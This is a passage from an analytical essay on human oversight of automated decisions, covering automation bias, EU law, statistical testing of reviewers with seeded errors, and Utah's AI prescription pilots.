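If people and software are to work together, the agency must also show that people can oversee the software. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use the software, and monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could adopt the software. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology.

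This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test its own staff far more easily than a citizen can prove afterwards that the staff were inattentive. But testing causes delay, and a small town may lack the research skills to do it. Laboratory tests can also overstate how well overseers perform. The Boston radiologists missed far more of the inserted cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so an agency that tests its staff only before deployment could greatly overestimate their performance.

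### What oversight offers besides accuracy

Defenders reply that human oversight has purposes other than catching errors. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". A person can hear about circumstances that the software cannot record, and can answer for the decision if someone challenges it. Green acknowledges that many people also find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Sterz and colleagues describe the hope that people are better at judging unusual cases and taking account of ethics and social norms.

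These are good reasons to involve people, but they do not require a person to approve every decision. Michigan's claimants needed an official to hear their side before the state took their money. Cigna's patients had a doctor's signature on their denials, but no doctor had considered their circumstances. A right to have a person reconsider a contested decision would protect dignity better than that signature and require far fewer reviews. Reviewers would not find most errors, though, because many people never appeal.

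Imperfect review may also be better than none. The reviewer in the first section catches 16 of 20 errors in 1,000 outputs but spoils 49 correct ones. If an uncaught error is k times as harmful as a spoiled output, the total harm is 20k without the reviewer and 4k + 49 with one, so review helps if k is greater than about 3. A missed bleed on a head scan is probably more than three times as harmful as a spoiled output, but a clumsy sentence in a routine letter may not be.

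A reduction in harm is still a poor reason to keep a bad system. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often with some human involvement as without it. An agency could cite that improvement to defend a process that still falsely accused thousands of people. Green objects to this kind of reassurance.

### Can the law require people to resist automation bias?

The EU AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. However, the Act only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when given faulty advice despite AI literacy training.

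The Act also places this duty on the provider, but the deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because they must give overseers the necessary competence and support. They also argue that the measures must work, since the Act requires effective oversight. Otherwise, a provider might comply just by adding a warning to the manual.

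Even on this reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. One bad decision rarely shows bias, because unbiased people also make mistakes, and recreating the work as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence is an expert's review of the working conditions and records, including time stamps on decisions.

Sometimes it is unclear which decision was right. In one example, the provider of a hiring tool promises that the selection rate for minority groups will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This misses the target, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's 80% figure. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, so it would be hard to prove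 that one who accepted the list had deferred to the tool.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias could make people reject too many good outputs. They want the technical standards that support the Act to refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement might be ideal, but they expect little willingness to bear the cost. The law can therefore require organisations to create conditions that make automation bias less likely, but it cannot guarantee that an individual will resist it.

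Involving a person may not satisfy other laws either. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In a case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the automated score had decisively shaped the final decision, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

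### Testing whether oversight works

Testing need not be very expensive if an organisation builds it into ordinary work. The table compares four measures a regulator could ask for.

| Measure | What a poor result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | Reviewers miss errors of this kind | Whether they catch other kinds |
| Time per case | Nobody could have read the file | Whether the reviewer thought about it |
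| Override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right | Reviewers are spoiling correct outputs | How many errors they let through |
| Approval rate | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself |

Time per case is easy to record and would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. But reviewers can meet a minimum time by leaving a file open, so review time is more useful as a warning sign than as proof of care.

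To measure override accuracy, someone else has to recheck the overrides. The reviewer in the earlier example has an override accuracy of about 25% if every flag leads to an override. A reviewer who overrides only the most obvious of the 20 errors scores 100% but misses the other 19, so a regulator needs both override accuracy and the hit rate.

Green describes guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. But a perfect reviewer of an accurate system would approve nearly everything, so a rule against high approval rates would penalise that reviewer and reward needless overrides.

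### How many seeded errors are enough?

A reviewer who catches every seeded error in a test may still miss some errors in ordinary work. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so:

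m ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a reviewer misses none of n seeded errors, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to one of the insurer's reviewers, who checks 120 claims a day. One claim in 100 contains a seeded error, which keeps errors rare enough for a realistic test.

| Seeded errors, none missed | True miss rate is below | Working days needed |
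|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25 |
| 60 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 250 |

The insurer's 84 reviewers would together see 60 seeded errors in less than a day, but the result would measure the team's average performance and could miss a careless reviewer. The errors must also resemble real ones and be independent, because 60 copies of the same mistake reveal little more than one.

Even a reviewer who misses only 1% of errors has a 55% chance of catching all 60 in the test. A test that allows one miss needs 93 seeded errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. An organisation should fix the number of errors in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps retesting until someone gets a perfect score. The Boston radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers, so they would have had practically no chance of passing a 60-error test. If a regulator requires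 a miss rate below 5%, human review alone may be unable to meet it for some work.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is running a one-year pilot, until 5 October 2027, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses facial images and clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments. The system offers only topical drugs and does not treat severe acne.

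Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors' involvement decreases in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, so weekly sampling would start after 600 patients, but this hardly changes the calculations.

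The rule of three can also give an upper limit for the system's own rate of serious errors. The table is based on one prescription per patient and an invented sample size of 20 a week.

| Review | Prescriptions | If doctors find no serious error, the rate is below | What review can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% | Any error the doctor notices |
| Daily review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% | Continued use of a wrong treatment |
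| Weekly sample | 300 over 15 weeks | 1% | Continued use by sampled patients, and repeats of a fault it reveals |

Approval in advance protects patients best, but reviewing 100 or even 500 cases is not enough to detect rare errors reliably. A serious error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients. The weekly sample could reveal a common fault or a large change in the error rate, but most patients would receive prescriptions that no doctor had seen. Fifteen weeks without an error in the sample show a rate below 1% only if the system and its patients stay much the same, so the count should start again after a major update.

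The rule applies only if doctors find no errors, so it suits serious mistakes but not every difference of opinion. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, a doctor would disagree with about 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, which would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 1% to 10%.

These limits also assume that the doctor recognises every serious error. If the doctor catches only a share h of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × h). With h at 70%, finding no serious errors in the first 100 patients shows only that the rate is below about 4.3%. Deliberately planting errors would help to estimate h, but ASCO AI in Oncology's account of the pilot does not mention this. The reviewing team also includes Nolla's chief medical adviser, so an outside check would be valuable.

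None of the stages includes a comparison group, so they can't show whether patients do better than they would with a dermatologist or with no treatment. This matters because the system's main expected benefit is reaching people who would otherwise go without care.

The pilot deals more convincingly with misplaced blame. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the activities the agreement permits. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, although the agreement does not settle every question of liability. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is also unclear whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device, a requirement that a state cannot waive.

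In an earlier Utah pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. Finding no serious errors in the first 250 would put the serious error rate for that class below about 1.2%. Checking each class separately is useful because a combined total could hide a fault that affected only one class. When Utah's Medical Board objected to a lack of clinical oversight, the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor approved every renewal in phase one, which answers the objection only for that phase.

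### Choosing among the remaining options

Regulators can also restrict what a system does so that less depends on review, as Utah does in both pilots. Its law requires pilot agreements to specify limits on the scope of use, including numerical limits, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes*. Doctronic may renew only 191 commonly prescribed drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The table compares these restrictions with the other options.

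| Option | Who proposes or uses it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on volume | Utah, in the early stages of its pilots | Fewer people benefit |
| Limit on cases per reviewer | Follows from Laux and Ruschemeier's point that deployers control workload | More qualified staff, or slower decisions |
| Narrower permitted uses | Utah, through its lists of treatments | People with complex needs may gain nothing |
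| Audits by sample | Utah, in the later stages | Most individual errors take effect |
| Reversible actions | Sterz and colleagues include reversing faulty decisions in oversight | Delay, and some harms cannot be undone |
| Refusing deployment | Green, for unacceptable or unproven uses | The system's benefits are lost |

A regulator could keep the possible harm in proportion to the evidence by letting the number of prescriptions grow only as evidence of safety accumulates. After 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, so the next 400 patients might receive about 12 seriously wrong prescriptions. After 500 without a serious error, the next 5,000 patients might receive about 30. That many errors may be acceptable for an acne cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can cause a fatal reaction.

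A limit on cases per reviewer leaves reviewers enough time for each check, but it doesn't reduce automation bias or supply missing facts. It is also expensive, because the number of reviewers has to grow as fast as the number of cases. A limit makes most sense where each case needs a person's judgment and qualified reviewers are available.

Late review is more useful when actions can be reversed. If Michigan had waited to collect money until an official had heard the claimant, a wrong finding would have been much easier to correct. The insurer could similarly hold refusals for a few days while reviewers check the doubtful ones, though customers would wait longer for answers. This does not work for emergency treatment, where delay can cause harm, or for a leak of private data, which nobody can take back.

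Refusing deployment is the safest choice only if the existing arrangement is acceptable. The Swedish clinics found more cancers with AI support, so a ban would have meant detecting fewer. But refusal is reasonable when errors are severe and irreversible and an organisation cannot show that its overseers catch them. The organisation can later propose a narrower use or provide better evidence.
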